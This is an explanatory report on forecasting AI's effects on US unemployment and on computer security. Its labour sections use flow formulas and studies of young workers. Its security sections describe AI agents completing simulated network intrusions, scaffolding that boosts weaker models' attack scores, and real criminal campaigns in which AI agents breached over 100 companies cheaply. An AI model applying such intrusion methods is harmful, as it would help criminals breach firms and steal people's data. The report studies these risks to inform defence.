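|---|---|---|
| Employed people who become unemployed each month (s) | 1.07% | 0.96% |
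| Unemployed people who find work each month (f) | 25% | 26.2% |
| Unemployment according to the formula | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| s needed for 10% unemployment, if f stays the same | 2.8% | 2.9% |
| Extra job losses a month | 2.8 million | 3.2 million |
| f needed for 10% unemployment, if s stays the same | 9.6% | 8.6% |

The number of people who move from work to unemployment each month is noisy. It ranged from 1.26 million to 1.6 million between May and October, so a forecaster should average several months.

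Actual unemployment in October was 4.1%, well above the 3.5% that the formula gives. The main reason is that the formula ignores people outside the labour force, who neither have a job nor look for one. In October 1.8 million of them started looking for work, while 1.6 million unemployed people stopped looking. The formula can include these moves if we redefine its two rates:

s = EU + EN × NU / (NU + NE)

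f = UE + UN × NE / (NU + NE)

Here E means employed, U unemployed and N outside the labour force, so EN is the monthly share of employed people who leave the labour force. The second part of s covers people who leave a job, spend time outside the labour force and return as jobseekers. October's figures give s = 1.75% and f = 42.4%, which imply that unemployment settles at 4.0%, close to the actual rate.

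In this fuller version, reaching 10% unemployment through job losses alone would take about 4.8 million extra job losses a month. The number is higher because many of the people who lost their jobs would stop looking for work and no longer count as unemployed. To capture them, the threshold for a shock to jobs also counts a fall in the share of adults with jobs. In the year to September 2026, unemployment fell from 4.4% to 4.2%, but the share of adults with jobs also fell, from 59.7% to 59.2% (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). The number of people outside the labour force rose by 2.3 million, and retirement probably explains much of that rise.

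We can also use the formula to turn an exposure count into a range for unemployment. The middle row of the 2026 index has 30.1 million workers in highly exposed jobs. If employers eliminated a fifth of those jobs over two years, which is purely an assumption, about six million jobs would be lost, or 250,000 a month (0.15% of employment). If the people who lost these jobs found work as quickly as other unemployed people, unemployment would rise from 4.1% to about 4.7%. If none of them found work within the two years, it would rise by 3.5 percentage points, to about 7.6%.

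Neither result reaches the five-point threshold for a large shock. With full credit for extra software, the same fifth is nine million jobs, and unemployment could rise by as much as 5.3 points, compared with only one point with no credit. The choice of δ can therefore decide whether a forecast contains a large shock.

### Why a hiring freeze can do as much as mass layoffs

If f falls from 25% to 9.6%, the average search for work lengthens from four months to more than ten. Unemployment then climbs gradually towards 10%, even though employers make no extra layoffs. It passes 9.1%, five points above where it began, after about 17 months, which is within the two-year limit.

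A single wave of layoffs has much less effect than a hiring freeze if employers keep hiring at the usual rate. If five million people lost their jobs in one month, unemployment would jump by about three points. If 25% of unemployed people still found work each month (f), only half a point of that increase would remain after six months. The recovery would actually be slower, because so many jobseekers would compete for the same vacancies that f would fall for a while. But layoffs would still have to continue month after month to keep unemployment high, whereas a hiring freeze keeps it high by preventing people who are already unemployed from finding work.

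A hiring freeze is also easier for an employer than layoffs. About 2.1% of US employees quit in September, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026). A firm that lost people at that rate every month and replaced nobody would shrink by 22% in a year, without severance pay or an announcement. If many firms did this at once, fewer people would risk quitting, so each firm would shrink more slowly. The harm would fall on people looking for jobs, and there is already some evidence that hiring of people aged 22 to 25 has slowed in jobs exposed to AI.

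The United States had a mild version of this in 2025. In November, unemployment reached its highest level in more than four years, although there were few layoffs (Horsley 2025, *Overdue jobs report shows the unemployment rate is inching up*, NPR). About a quarter of the unemployed had been out of work for more than six months. The government first estimated November's unemployment rate at 4.6% and later revised it to 4.5% (Fox Business, *US economy added 50K jobs in December as unemployment rate declines*).

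That episode is good evidence for the mechanism but poor evidence about AI, because high interest rates and uncertainty over trade policy stalled hiring in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *More jobs are open, but hiring remains sluggish* (2026). Hiring has improved in 2026, with employers adding an average of 86,000 jobs a month, but it is still slow. Averages also hide differences between industries. In October overall layoffs fell to their lowest in more than two years, while the layoff rate in the information sector reached 2.7%, the highest on record except at the start of the pandemic, according to NDTV Profit's *US Job Openings Rise To Highest Since 2024, Layoffs Drop* (2026).

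### What sets the speed

The rise in unemployment depends on how quickly employers cut jobs as well as how many they cut. If they took ten years instead of two to cut those six million jobs, the monthly loss would be 50,000 and unemployment would rise by only about a tenth of a point.

How much unemployment AI causes depends first on how quickly firms adopt it. Usage data show that even simple use is patchy. In the data that Mouchel and colleagues use, only 7.6% of tasks pass Anthropic's test for observed use. These data can't show whether managers have reorganised work around AI, and a firm that makes little use of Claude may use other AI. But such low use is evidence against the idea that AI has already taken over most exposed work.

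Cost is the next constraint, and the price of the AI is often the smaller part of it. Suppose a task takes a person h hours at an hourly wage w. An AI attempt costs a, a person needs v hours to check it, and the attempt succeeds with probability p. If the person redoes every failure, AI saves money only when

a + v × w < p × h × w

If a task takes an hour at a wage of $40 and an AI attempt costs $1, using AI saves money once it succeeds more than about 28% of the time, assuming each attempt takes 15 minutes to check. If checking takes 45 minutes, the threshold rises to about 78%. Cheaper AI would barely change either figure. The time needed for checking helps explain why AI can spread quickly in programming, where automatic tests do some of the checking, and slowly in work where mistakes are hard to spot. It also helps explain why measures based on finished work can be so much lower than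 exposure scores. Lund and colleagues report that in 2025 the best agents acceptably completed only 2.5% of the real freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. That result predates the systems of 2026, so only the method is still a useful guide.

Lower prices can also save some jobs, and how many depends on how strongly customers respond. Let g be the factor by which output per worker rises, and ε the elasticity of demand, meaning the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If labour is the only cost and competition passes all the savings on to customers, the number of workers changes by a factor of

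g^(ε − 1)

If output per worker doubles, the industry needs 29% fewer people when the price elasticity of demand, ε, is 0.5, and 41% more when it is 1.5. Demand for tax returns probably doesn't rise much when they get cheaper, since most people need exactly one a year, but demand for custom software might rise a lot. Demand rises less if firms keep the savings as profit instead of cutting prices. The formula also leaves out the fall in spending by displaced workers, which could put other people out of work.

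The last influence is how easily displaced people move into other work. The unemployment formula uses one value of f for everybody, but a translator whose whole occupation is shrinking will usually take longer to find a job than a waiter whose restaurant has closed. Retraining helps only if it leads to an occupation that is hiring, and a two-year course comes too late to prevent a rise in unemployment within those two years.

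If AI doubles output per worker in all 30.1 million highly exposed jobs within two years, and ε is 0.5, employers eliminate about 8.8 million jobs, or 367,000 a month. Unemployment then rises by about 0.8 percentage points if displaced workers find jobs at the normal rate, and by slightly more than five if none of them finds work. On this rough estimate, which uses the middle exposure count, a large shock within two years would require either very fast adoption with almost no displaced workers finding new jobs, or a hiring freeze that spreads well beyond the exposed jobs. The hiring freeze seems the most likely route, because firms can stop hiring when they expect AI to improve, before it has replaced anybody.

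### Common errors

The most common mistake is to assume that jobs exposed to AI will be lost. According to the Anthropic report on observed exposure, a prominent study classed about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable to offshoring, but a decade later employment in most of them had kept growing at a healthy rate. Firms could have moved that work abroad but mostly didn't. The same report found only limited evidence that AI had affected employment by early 2026.

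Saved hours don't convert directly into lost jobs, although people estimate unemployment as if they did. If AI halves the time needed for tasks that take up a quarter of someone's hours, it saves an eighth of their hours. A department of 100 such workers might manage with 88, but an office with one bookkeeper still needs a bookkeeper. Small firms employ a large part of the workforce, so this affects national totals.

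Layoff announcements are easy to misjudge because layoffs are so common. US employers lay off or discharge about 1.6 million people in an ordinary month. A company that cuts 50,000 jobs makes headlines, but it adds only 3% to one month's total, and many of those people will soon find other jobs.

Relying on a single exposure score is another weakness. Lund and colleagues summarise a 2025 study by Frank and colleagues, which compared a decade of such scores and found that they agree only weakly and sometimes point in opposite directions. Even a combination of five scores explained only about 30% of the differences in unemployment risk between occupations, though this was much more than any single score explained.

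New work may not appear in time for people who lose their jobs to AI, even though it has in the past. Textile workers and typists lost their jobs over decades, during which many retired and their children trained for something else. Even if new tasks eventually replace every job lost to AI, people could be out of work for, say, three years before that happens.

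## How to read employment data for signs of AI

A large AI shock to jobs would eventually show up in national unemployment figures, but none had by late 2026. US employers added 165,000 jobs in October, bringing the total to 159.3 million, and unemployment fell to 4.1%, according to EconoTimes' *US payroll growth rises to 165,000 jobs in October from September* (2026). Economists expected about 90,000 more jobs and the same unemployment rate in the November report, due on 4 December.

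These figures are far from the best-known forecast of AI unemployment. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. That period ends in May 2030, so he could still be right. To reach 10% by then, unemployment would have to rise by an average of about 0.14 percentage points a month from October 2026, which is slower than it rose in the recession of 2007–09. But the political writer Richard Hanania says one has to try really hard to see any movement towards Amodei's numbers (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*), and that is a fair description of the national figures.

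Amodei has since suggested that when AI automates 90% of a job, everyone may end up doing the other 10%. Each worker could then produce ten times as much, so everyone would stay employed only if demand for the work also rose tenfold.

In November 2026, economists at the bank Goldman Sachs wrote that layoffs had stayed historically low, despite fears at the start of the year of a wave driven by AI. They think the layoffs are only delayed, and expect another year of little hiring or firing before AI has a larger effect. According to Lichtenberg, new claims for unemployment benefit averaged 195,000 a week in early November, the lowest on record. Such low claims are hard to reconcile with mass displacement in 2026, but we can't use them to judge whether Goldman is right about 2028.

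### What the national figures can hide

One month's job growth figure is unreliable. The government first estimated that employers added 29,000 jobs in September and then raised the figure to 60,000, as AskTraders' *US Jobs Report Preview* (2026) notes. The survey behind these estimates has a margin of error of more than 100,000 jobs either way, so the difference between September and October could be mostly noise.

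Unemployment can also stay low when demand for workers is weak, so anyone who watches only the unemployment rate could miss a slowdown in hiring. Tighter immigration policy and the retirement of the baby boomers have left fewer people competing for jobs. Some economists quoted by The Straits Times think almost no net job growth is now needed to keep unemployment steady, though such weak growth would have raised it in the past. The payroll processor ADP reports the lowest job turnover it has seen outside the pandemic, according to The Business Times' *US companies added 76,000 jobs in November* (2026).

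National totals also combine the jobs AI creates with any it destroys. US factories and construction firms added 196,000 jobs in the first ten months of 2026, 23% of all new US jobs in that period, after shedding 117,000 in 2025. Spending on data centre construction reached an annual rate of $105 billion in October, nearly double the rate a year earlier. AI investment can't account for all 196,000 jobs, since factories and builders have other customers. But it could be hiding some loss of office jobs to AI, and would stop doing so if the investment boom ended.

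Splitting the total by industry helps a little. In ADP's data, construction, education and health care added jobs in every month of 2026, while employment in professional and business services fell over the year, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). The decline is roughly what one would expect if AI were replacing office workers, but it is only weak evidence because "professional and business services" includes cleaners, security guards and temporary staff as well as lawyers and accountants.

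### Young workers in exposed jobs

To find an AI effect, researchers need to compare workers whom AI should affect a lot with similar workers it should affect less. The most influential comparison is *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). It uses ADP payroll records for between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that appear in the data continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, mainly using the 2023 scores from *GPTs are GPTs*, and tracks employment by age from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

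They find no widespread displacement. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose by about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by 11%, while in the other three it grew by 10%. The headline figure comes from dividing one by the other:

shortfall = 1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 19%

Employment of young people in exposed jobs is 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with their employment in other jobs. Almost half of that gap comes from growth in the other jobs, so employment in exposed jobs fell by less than 19%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

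Comparing employment in exposed and less exposed jobs can count the same person twice. Suppose there are 100 young people in each kind of job. If ten who would have become programmers become dental assistants instead, exposed employment falls to 90 and other employment rises to 110. Exposed employment is then 18% lower than other employment, even though nobody is out of work. The real data resemble this example in that total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by only 1.9%. However, employment in less exposed jobs grew by 5% to 16% in every age group, with no clear pattern by age, so young workers don't seem to have crowded into them.

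The gap comes mostly from reduced hiring. Since 2022, the rate at which young workers leave or lose their jobs has fallen at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Layoff statistics would therefore miss most of the effect.

The best evidence that AI is involved comes from how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of conversations with Claude to distinguish occupations where people mostly have AI do the task from those where they mostly have it help. Among the youngest workers, employment fell only where AI mostly did the task, by about 10% for each standard deviation of this kind of use, and the effect was smaller among older workers. Higher interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce that pattern.

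The figures from successive versions of the paper aren't directly comparable. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine* of November 2025 reported a 16% decline after controlling for whatever else was happening at each firm, and the original version, three months earlier, reported 13%. The 19% figure doesn't include that control. Without it, the gap was already 15% in July 2025, so it widened by four points in about a year. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), which summarises the update, also discloses that the estimates with firm controls became more sensitive to technical choices after the researchers improved their data, which weakens one of their better answers to sceptics.

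Even if AI caused the whole gap, it would be far too small to count as a large shock. Workers aged 22 to 25 hold less than a tenth of the jobs in the sample, and 57% of them were in the exposed groups at the start. The shortfall is therefore at most about 1.2% of all jobs in the sample, and it built up over more than three and a half years. If none of the people who would have held those jobs had found other work, unemployment would be about one percentage point higher, compared with the threshold for a large shock of five points within two years.

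### Other explanations for the gap

Economists at Google blamed interest rates for the gap soon after the first version appeared, as Fortune (2026) reported. The Federal Reserve had begun raising rates in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations hardly changes (17.9% without the control, 17.8% with it). This test is weaker than it looks because their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, whereas the exposed jobs are mostly in offices.

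Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation makes much more difference. It halves the gap from 18% to 9%, and in a second sample it cuts the gap from 19% to 6%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Perhaps something other than AI has hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But AI is good at the written, formal knowledge that universities teach, so controlling for education may also remove part of AI's effect. The data can't separate these two possibilities.

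Timing is also a problem for the AI explanation. David Deming, an economist at Harvard, points out in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to decline about six months before ChatGPT came out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that exposed jobs were already losing ground. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose by 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then fell by 30. They attribute 13 points of that fall to the end of the pandemic boom, which can't explain the other 17.

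Deming suspects remote work. Managers find it harder to train beginners they rarely meet, so firms with remote staff may prefer experienced people. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York still found a gap between younger and older workers in occupations with the same AI exposure, according to The Daily Upside. Lambert and Schindler (2026) reached a similar conclusion from online professional profiles and job advertisements, where the link between AI exposure and employment became much weaker once they accounted for remote work.

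Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated that analysis as closely as they could with payroll data, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the share of new hires who were young. The two teams define "junior" differently, one by role and the other by age, and their data cover different people. It is hard to tell who is right because most jobs that people can do from home are computer jobs, which are also the ones AI can help with. Exceptions such as bank tellers and receptionists, who have to be at their workplaces but are fairly exposed to AI, are more informative. Among jobs that have to be done in person, the more exposed ones have also had slower growth in young workers' employment, so remote work is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

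The most serious doubt about the 19% is whether it holds outside ADP's customers. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations was 13.2% in the ADP sample but only 2.2% in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the true value of that smaller gap could easily be zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute part of the difference to recent revisions to the survey. The ADP sample also overrepresents large firms and includes very few with fewer than ten employees. According to The Business Times, workplaces with fewer than 20 employees accounted for more than half of US job growth over the past year, so some of the missing entry-level jobs may have moved to small firms. However, government administrative records show a broadly similar pattern to the ADP data by age and industry.

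In early 2026, unemployment was 5.6% for recent graduates and 4.2% for the country as a whole, although the two rates had been nearly identical four years earlier, as Zahn (2026) reports in *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates?*. This gap alone is weak evidence of an AI effect, because young people without degrees have also been losing ground. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* finds that unemployment has risen over three years for young workers with and without degrees, even though those without are considerably less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI.

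The summer of 2026 was a good time to check whether AI had suddenly made it much harder for graduates to find their first jobs. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses a monthly government survey to compare recent graduates' unemployment in June to August with the same months in the previous four years, because their unemployment rate is always nearly two points higher in summer. It finds no jump, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two points but did not change the result.

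This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in 2026. It is weaker evidence against a slow decline, because a problem that began building in 2023 would already affect the data for earlier summers. The survey also includes relatively few recent graduates each month, so it could miss a modest effect. A graduate who gives up on programming and takes a restaurant job still counts as employed.

In Denmark, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations about their use of chatbots and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they found no significant effect on pay or hours in any of the occupations and could rule out average changes of more than about 2%. The official records are much more precise than the answers in a typical survey, but the results predate capable AI agents. Brynjolfsson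 and colleagues also mention that comparing people who use AI with people who don't can miss the effects of anticipation. A firm that stops hiring this year because it expects to use AI next year would be in this year's comparison group.

Together, these studies make it likely that firms have become more reluctant to hire young people for exposed jobs. AI is probably one of the reasons, but treating 19% as the size of its effect goes far beyond what the researchers claim.

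### Why announced job cuts are weak evidence

Announced job cuts get more attention than any of this research. Most headlines rely on a monthly count by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026, up 71% from 43,994 in October (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). The May total was 97,006. AI did not change fast enough to explain these swings, which depend on when a few large companies publish their plans.

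The reasons companies give for job cuts are even less stable. They attributed 20,992 of the November cuts to AI, more than 16 times as many as in October, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) from the Chinese financial site 中财网. AI's share of announced cuts rose from about 3% to 28% in one month.

A single plan can account for much of a month's announced job cuts and take years to carry out. Ohio-based Procter & Gamble said in November that it would cut 20% to 30% of its product-supply workforce by 2030. Employers in Ohio announced 15,790 cuts that month, compared with 1,380 a year earlier, and most of the increase was probably this one plan. Some of those jobs may disappear through retirement, and the company may decide to keep others.

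Companies also have reasons to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Investors would rather hear that a firm is becoming more efficient than that it hired too many people or that its sales are falling. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whom Fairlie and Wu quote, calls AI a convenient scapegoat and says that until December 2025 it wasn't good enough to do the jobs firms were cutting. Advice from Challenger and the labour-data company Lightcast, reported in Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), suggests checking whether a company's plan names the work that AI will change. An insurer that says which claims its software now handles is more believable than one that mentions "AI efficiencies".

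Companies attributed 142,393 layoffs to AI in the year to November, up 160% on the same period of 2025. Even if AI really caused all of them, they average about 13,000 a month, which is less than 1% of ordinary monthly layoffs. The true number of jobs lost to AI could also be higher, because a firm that stops replacing people who leave has no layoffs to announce.

A fall in total announced job cuts is not reliable evidence that AI is harmless, either. Employers announced 41% fewer cuts in the first 11 months of 2026 than a year earlier, but more than half of the decline came from government, where cuts fell by 92% after the mass dismissals of 2025. In technology, announced cuts rose by 16%. In November, insurers and makers of consumer products also blamed AI for job cuts (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026). If that continues for several months and payrolls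 in those industries start to fall, it will be a much stronger sign of AI's effects than one month's jump in cuts.

### What a real shock would look like

Firms usually take the cheapest step first, so the signs of an AI unemployment shock should appear in roughly this order:

| Sign | Where to look | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Firms hire fewer beginners for exposed jobs than for others | Payroll data by age and occupation | Yes in ADP's data, much weaker in a national survey |
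| 2. Employment of experienced workers in those jobs falls behind too | The same data | Not clearly |
| 3. Layoffs rise in exposed jobs at many firms | Layoff rates by industry, benefit claims by occupation | High in the information sector in October, low overall |
| 4. Unemployed people take longer to find work | Share of the unemployed who find jobs each month | No sudden fall; about 26% in October |
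| 5. Unemployment rises by about 0.2 points a month while output keeps growing | National jobs and output figures | No |
| 6. The lost jobs don't come back in the next recovery | Employment by occupation over several years | Too early to know |

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* tracks the first two signs every month. The group to watch is workers aged 26 to 30. In the sample that Brynjolfsson and colleagues prefer, this group's employment in the most exposed jobs has fallen 5% behind its employment in the least exposed jobs, a gap that could be chance. In another of their samples, the gap is about 7%. If the gap widens and also appears among workers in their thirties, AI will have begun to affect experienced workers, who far outnumber those starting their careers.

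The fifth sign is the one that would make the shock large, since a rise of 0.2 points a month adds up to about five points over two years. Growing output helps distinguish AI from an ordinary recession, in which firms cut jobs because they are selling less. If AI is replacing workers, firms can produce as much as before with fewer people, so output per worker should rise sharply in the industries that are cutting jobs. The two would be harder to tell apart if displaced workers spent so much less that sales fell as well.

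The signs could also arrive out of order. Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, estimates that AI could displace up to 9% of workers over the whole transition. He also estimates that automation displaces few people in a healthy economy but many in a downturn. Routine work, such as clerical work and machine operation, shrank as a share of US employment in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and the share never recovered. If AI follows the same pattern, signs two to five could arrive within a few months of each other, and growing output would no longer help to identify the cause.

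In a recession, the best early test of whether AI is causing job losses would be which workers lose their jobs. Recessions usually hit construction and manufacturing harder than office work. If accountants and programmers lost jobs faster than builders in the next one, and faster than they themselves did in 2008, AI would be a much more plausible cause than it is today.

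## How to estimate what AI agents can do to computer security

AI's effect on computer security is easier to study than its effect on jobs, where economists needed years of payroll records to find even a disputed result. Researchers can give an AI agent a network to break into and record how far it gets. But the damage to real companies and hospitals also depends on how much each attempt costs, how many weak targets there are and how quickly defenders respond.

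### What an intrusion consists of

An intruder first finds a weakness, such as a flaw in a program or a stolen password, and uses it to get into one machine. One machine is rarely worth much, so the intruder then gathers more passwords and permissions and spreads through the network. The last step is to take something, such as card numbers, or stop something, such as a hospital's booking system. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by Booz Allen, a consultancy that also sells security products, divides the sequence into seven stages, and an attack can fail at any of them.

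AI greatly reduces the human work needed to find weaknesses, because most of the search is tedious and leads nowhere, and agents can search many targets at once. Spreading through a network used to take an experienced person who could change plans when something didn't work, but agents can now do some of that too. They help less with the last step, when a criminal has to sell the stolen data or collect a ransom without getting caught.

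Some evidence suggests that attackers now need less skill. Geller (2026), in *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*, reports on a CrowdStrike study of four groups that used agents. Two had only simple software connecting the model to its tools, but still broke into "numerous organizations". CrowdStrike concluded that the main limit on such a campaign is the budget for AI use, and it expects low-skilled hackers to become much more dangerous within a year. CrowdStrike sells protection against these attacks, and the four groups it was able to observe may not be typical.

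### Tests on simulated networks

The most informative public tests come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that often examines new models before their release. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small company network. It has 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had ever completed it. Mythos averaged 22 steps, and the next best model averaged 16.

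A newer version of Mythos finished 6 of 10 attempts in May, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. With so few attempts, the difference between 3 and 6 could easily be chance. But the newer version also finished 3 of 10 attempts on Cooling Tower, a simulated network with industrial equipment that the April version had failed to finish.

Long attacks reward small gains in reliability. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, and a model got through each with probability q, its chance of finishing would be

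P = q^32

A model that completes each step 96.3% of the time would finish 30% of its attempts, and one that completes each step 98.4% of the time would finish 60%. Real steps differ in difficulty, and a model may get stuck on one it can't do. Still, the formula helps explain how models can go from finishing almost no attacks to finishing many within a few months.

Like METR, AISI also measures time horizons, using shorter tasks that each test one or two hacking skills. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of task a model could complete 80% of the time was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. The length grows about 2.8-fold a year at the first rate and about 5.9-fold at the second. The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, so it doesn't depend on one unusual result.

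Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether a faster trend had begun. Its test was nearly too easy to measure further improvement. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos completed all six every time, even though AISI had set a low limit on computing to keep models comparable.

AISI therefore spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated research company with much stronger protection. Unlike AISI's other networks, it has no route that the designers planted for the attacker to find. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, as AISI's *GPT-6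 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports. Twelve successes in 12 attempts are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 78%, which would still be very high.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and $168 of AI use, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed and tested hypotheses about the protected services and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier networks.

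### What the test networks leave out

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower have no active defenders and don't penalize the agent for setting off an alarm. Zero Energy has automatic protection on its machines, but nobody monitors the alerts or removes the intruder. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards. The simulated company has no real employees, and one standard Windows protection didn't work. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones, so the result is weaker evidence about whether models can break into a network than about what they can do once inside.

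AISI's tests understate the models' abilities in some ways, because AISI did not try to find the best supporting software or let a skilled person guide the agent. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's view that the findings are "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable for what the models can do on an unmonitored network, but it doesn't follow for a monitored one, where defenders would have 15 hours to notice an agent that spends that long experimenting.

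The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on real, current software and devices. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It found several previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used database system. But it solved none of the hardest group of challenges and had no success against fully hardened targets. OpenAI still placed the model at its "Critical" level for computer security, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines partly by an ability to attack "many well-protected systems" without step-by-step human guidance. The test results are consistent with that rating only if "well-protected" means something less than "fully hardened".

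Irregular's results on evasion may matter more. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on those tasks, compared with 51% for its predecessor, while its scores for finding and exploiting flaws rose sharply. If this pattern holds more generally, agents are improving faster at breaking in than at staying hidden, and security has worsened less for organisations with good monitoring than the headline results suggest.

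Booz Allen tested AI models on a defended network with intrusion sensors. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 13 points without supporting software, compared with 80 for Mythos, but rivalled Mythos when given supporting software built for attacks. Booz Allen has since updated its ranking with newer models, but the effect of the software is more useful to know than the ranking, because a developer that restricts only its best model may leave attackers with a weaker one that performs almost as well with the right software.

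### What a breach costs

The best evidence on how much time and effort an attack takes comes from a real criminal operation. *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*, an October 2026 Reuters report republished by NDTV, describes a single operator whose agents attacked more than 1,200 websites from 25 September and broke into sites belonging to more than 100 companies. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, could watch because the operator had left the control software exposed to the internet. The instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long, and a successful break-in typically took about 23 hours.

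Fagerland estimated that the campaign used about $5,000 worth of AI, or at most $50 per company breached. TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* notes that this figure is not a billed amount. The estimate also excludes the operator's time and equipment. Reuters identified the victims from the operator's records, and only a few companies have confirmed an incident.

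Dividing Reuters's 100 breached companies by its 1,200 attacked sites gives only a rough success rate, because one company can own several sites. NorForge estimates a success rate of around 10%, at an average cost of about $5 per attempt, according to The Ritz Herald's *One Hacker, $5,000, More Than 100 Breaches*.

Another campaign had a much lower success rate. A Chinese-speaking attacker used a DeepSeek model to scan more than 460 targets and breached at least three organisations, or about 0.7%, according to a summary by CybersecAsia. The agent may have contributed little even to those breaches, since Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attributes the campaign's confirmed impact to manual work. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because scanning a target takes much less effort than attacking it for a day. But they show that a forecast could be badly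 wrong if it treated either campaign as typical.

A low success rate protects people only if failures are expensive. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, then on average

cost per breach = c / p

and attacking pays whenever a breach is worth more than that. Suppose a hired hacker charges $50 an hour, spends 20 hours on each target and succeeds one time in ten. Each breach then costs $10,000, so most small firms aren't worth attacking. An agent that costs $5 an attempt and succeeds equally often brings the figure down to $50. Even if it succeeds only 0.7% of the time, a breach costs about $700.

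Small firms have long relied on being too unimportant to attack, and that protection disappears first. What they hold can be worth well over $50. Reuters mentions another campaign, documented in September, in which agents helped steal at least 600,000 card records from 25 companies. Even at $1 a record, that averages $24,000 a company.

If an agent's attacks succeed 10% of the time, whether repeated attacks would eventually breach every site depends on whether success varies by attempt or by site. If each attempt had a 10% chance of breaching any site, a site attacked once a month would have a 72% chance of being breached within a year. But perhaps one site in ten has a flaw that the agent can find, and the other nine don't. Repeating the attack with the same agent would then achieve little, and fixing the vulnerable sites would stop almost all the breaches. The second case is probably closer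 to the truth for any one model, but a better model would find flaws in more sites.

Cheap breaches cause a large shock only if there are enough of them or each does enough harm. The table shows what a wave of breaches would take to do $10 billion of harm at the rates in the Reuters report, which are about 12 sites attacked and $50 spent per company breached.

| Average loss per company | Companies breached | Sites attacked | Cost of AI use |
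|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1 million | 12 million | $50 million |
| $100,000 | 100,000 | 1.2 million | $5 million |
| $1 million | 10,000 | 120,000 | $500,000 |

A large criminal group could probably afford any of these, but it would have more trouble finding that many companies with such weak defences and so much to lose. SharkNinja, one of the victims, said the hackers had reached only a separate site with product support information. Break-ins of that sort would have to happen on an enormous scale to pass the threshold.

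Attacks on widely shared software, such as NotPetya, could pass the threshold far more easily. Even fewer breaches could pass the threshold for essential services, since one intrusion could be enough if it stopped a water company or a payment system for three days. Cost per breach is therefore a good guide to the amount of ordinary crime, but not to the chance of a single disaster.

### How far behind open-weight models are

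Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once it is released, so defenders need to know how soon one will match today's best closed model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months in 2025.

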